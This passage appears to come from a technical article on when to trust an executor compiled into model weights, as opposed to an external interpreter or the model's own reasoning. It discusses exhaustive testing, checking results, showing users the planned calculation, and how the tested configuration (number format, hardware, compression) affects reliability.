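Compiled weights make the most sense when the set of possible inputs is small and fixed. Someone can then test every input, as Sah did with his 576 logical formulas, or prove a bound that covers them all. His arithmetic circuit also has clear limits, but a user who multiplies two six-digit numbers will exceed them and get the host model's own answer. An application with this kind of executor should therefore show when the executor was active. If users can ask for any program, a general interpreter outside the model is much safer.

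The model's own reasoning can be acceptable when the result is easy to check. A program can verify a completed Sudoku almost instantly by checking the original clues and the 27 rows, columns and boxes. It can reject a wrong grid and have the model try again, so a model that solves only two thirds of puzzles may still be useful. For a total of 10,000 invoices, the obvious check is to add them again with ordinary software, which makes the model's answer unnecessary.

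Such a check doesn't detect whether the model misunderstood the question. The model might correctly add up last year's invoices when the user wanted this year's. For important requests, the application should show the user the chosen inputs and the planned calculation before running it.

The last consideration is who verified the executor and which configuration they tested. For an external tool, the configuration includes the interpreter version and the software that passes results back to the model. For compiled weights, it also includes the number format, the hardware and any compression. Sah's circuit passed its arithmetic tests in FP32, but compressing its weights to 8 bits would break it. Anyone planning to rely on a compiled executor should ask for test results from the exact configuration they will run, preferably produced by someone other than the executor's author.
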